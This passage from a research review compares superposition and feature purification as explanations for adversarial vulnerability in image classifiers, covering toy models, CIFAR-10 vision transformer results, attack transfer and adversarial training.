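Each input number was evidence for one class, and the correct label was the class with the most total evidence, so the experimenters could check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer. PGD perturbations closely matched the formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

This agreement is expected, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and it would also hold in a linear network without superposition. Superposition does affect what the perturbation contains. If the class directions are at right angles, the attack changes only the evidence for classes s and t. If they overlap, it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to how strongly each one's direction overlaps with w_t − w_s.

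When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight, although adding classes also makes the task harder.

The overlaps also affected whether attacks transferred. Two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same overlaps, so the same perturbations work best against both. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 33% when the inputs occurred in pairs. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

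Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the classifier. For each attack, they used the overlaps to predict how the scores of classes other than the source and target would change, and compared that prediction with the actual change.

| Dimensions before the classifier | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 2/255 |
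|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In the narrowest networks, the overlaps predicted much of the attack's side effect on other classes. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack did not track accuracy on clean inputs, so vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. It did not track the overlap either, and cutting the overlap by four-fifths left the networks almost as easy to fool. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, so superposition could still be a cause, but overlap between the class directions cannot be the main reason the widest network fails. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

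### Which features adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. Elimadi used the same toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the standard model dropped none at the two highest levels.

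The match is exact, but Elimadi built the data in a way that makes it likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4, whereas a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase or imitate many weak features at once. Together, the 70 weak features contain only about 0.3% of the input's energy, so a model that drops them loses almost nothing.

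The model was also trained to rebuild its input rather than predict labels, so Elimadi's weak features are faint but do not help to classify anything, unlike the non-robust features in the retraining experiments. Elimadi describes them as an approximation. The result shows that adversarial training can remove faint features from a toy model, but not that robust image classifiers drop the features Ilyas and colleagues identified.

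### Feature purification

Vulnerability can also arise when features do not overlap at all. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study images made by adding a few patterns from a dictionary M₁, …, M_d, all at right angles to one another. Each pattern counts for or against the label by an amount sᵢ. They prove that after ordinary training of a network with one hidden layer, the weights of many neurons are, up to scale, approximately

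w ≈ Mⱼ + c Σ sᵢMᵢ, summed over all i other than j.

The first term is a pure feature, and the second is a "dense mixture" containing a little of every other feature. If each image contains about k of the d patterns, c is about k/d.

An ordinary image barely activates the mixture because it contains few of the patterns, whereas a perturbation along the mixture contains all of them. Ignoring constants, the mixture's response per unit of length is at most about k/d for an ordinary image and k/√d for such a perturbation. With 10,000 patterns, of which 28 are present, these values are 0.0028 and 0.28, a hundredfold difference.

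The mixtures come from gradient descent. Each training step adds a little of whatever correlates with the label on average, and in this model that includes the sum of all the patterns, weighted by sᵢ. Ordinary images barely activate the mixtures, so training on them does little to remove them. The theorem holds even with unlimited training data, so overfitting is not the cause. Adversarial training supplies images that do activate the mixtures, and Allen-Zhu and Li prove that it removes their effect while changing the weights only slightly, which they call feature purification.

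Experiments on CIFAR-10 support parts of this account. Allen-Zhu and Li found that it took more of a robust network's features to rebuild a perturbation from a standard network than one from a robust network, as expected if the standard network's perturbation is a dense mixture. They also trained layers of a ResNet-34 normally and then adversarially. Most neurons' weights stayed close to their earlier values during the adversarial training, while robust accuracy rose from zero to over 42%. But they stopped once accuracy matched that of an adversarially trained network, because the neurons might otherwise have changed too much. The small change in the weights therefore depends partly on where training started and when it stopped.

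### Where the explanations differ

Superposition and feature purification both describe perturbations as mixtures of many features, so both can explain why people see no object in them. They differ on what would remove the vulnerability. If overlap is the cause, a layer wide enough to keep its features at right angles to each other should be robust, as in the linear networks of Stevinson and colleagues. But in Allen-Zhu and Li's model, ordinary training produces a fragile network even though the features are at right angles and there are more neurons than features.

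They also predict different effects of adversarial training. In Elimadi's account, whole features disappear. Allen-Zhu and Li say that the network only cleans up the features it has, without learning new ones or removing old ones. The increases that Bereska and colleagues measured do not fit a general rule that features disappear, nor do they easily fit a fixed set of features. A more direct test would be to identify features in a standard network, continue with adversarial training, and check whether each feature vanishes, survives in a purer form or overlaps less with the others.

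The two explanations also differ on transfer between networks. The dense mixture depends on the data and labels, not on the starting weights, so Allen-Zhu and Li expect a perturbation along it to fool independently trained networks, even when the patterns occur independently of one another. In the superposition experiments, there was almost no transfer when the inputs were independent. However, the two groups studied different tasks, and both mechanisms could operate in the same image classifier.

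Neither explanation alone predicts a perturbation's frequency band. Gorton and Lewis list "unstructured high-frequency noise" among the observations that superposition explains, but a mixture of unrelated features does not have to be fine-grained. If the features are mixed with random signs, the mixture's average power at each frequency is the sum of the features' powers at that frequency. So mixing smooth features gives smooth, cloudy patterns with no recognisable object, and mixing fine textures gives fine-grained ones.

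In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the dictionary contains as many patterns as the image has dimensions, so a mixture of all of them with equal weights and random signs has a flat spectrum on average. This resembles the nearly flat spectrum of CIFAR-10 perturbations, but the same assumptions also give the model's images a flat spectrum, whereas the power of real photographs falls steeply with frequency. To predict the spectrum of real perturbations, either account would need to specify which spatial patterns the network's features respond to and how strongly each contributes to the mixture.
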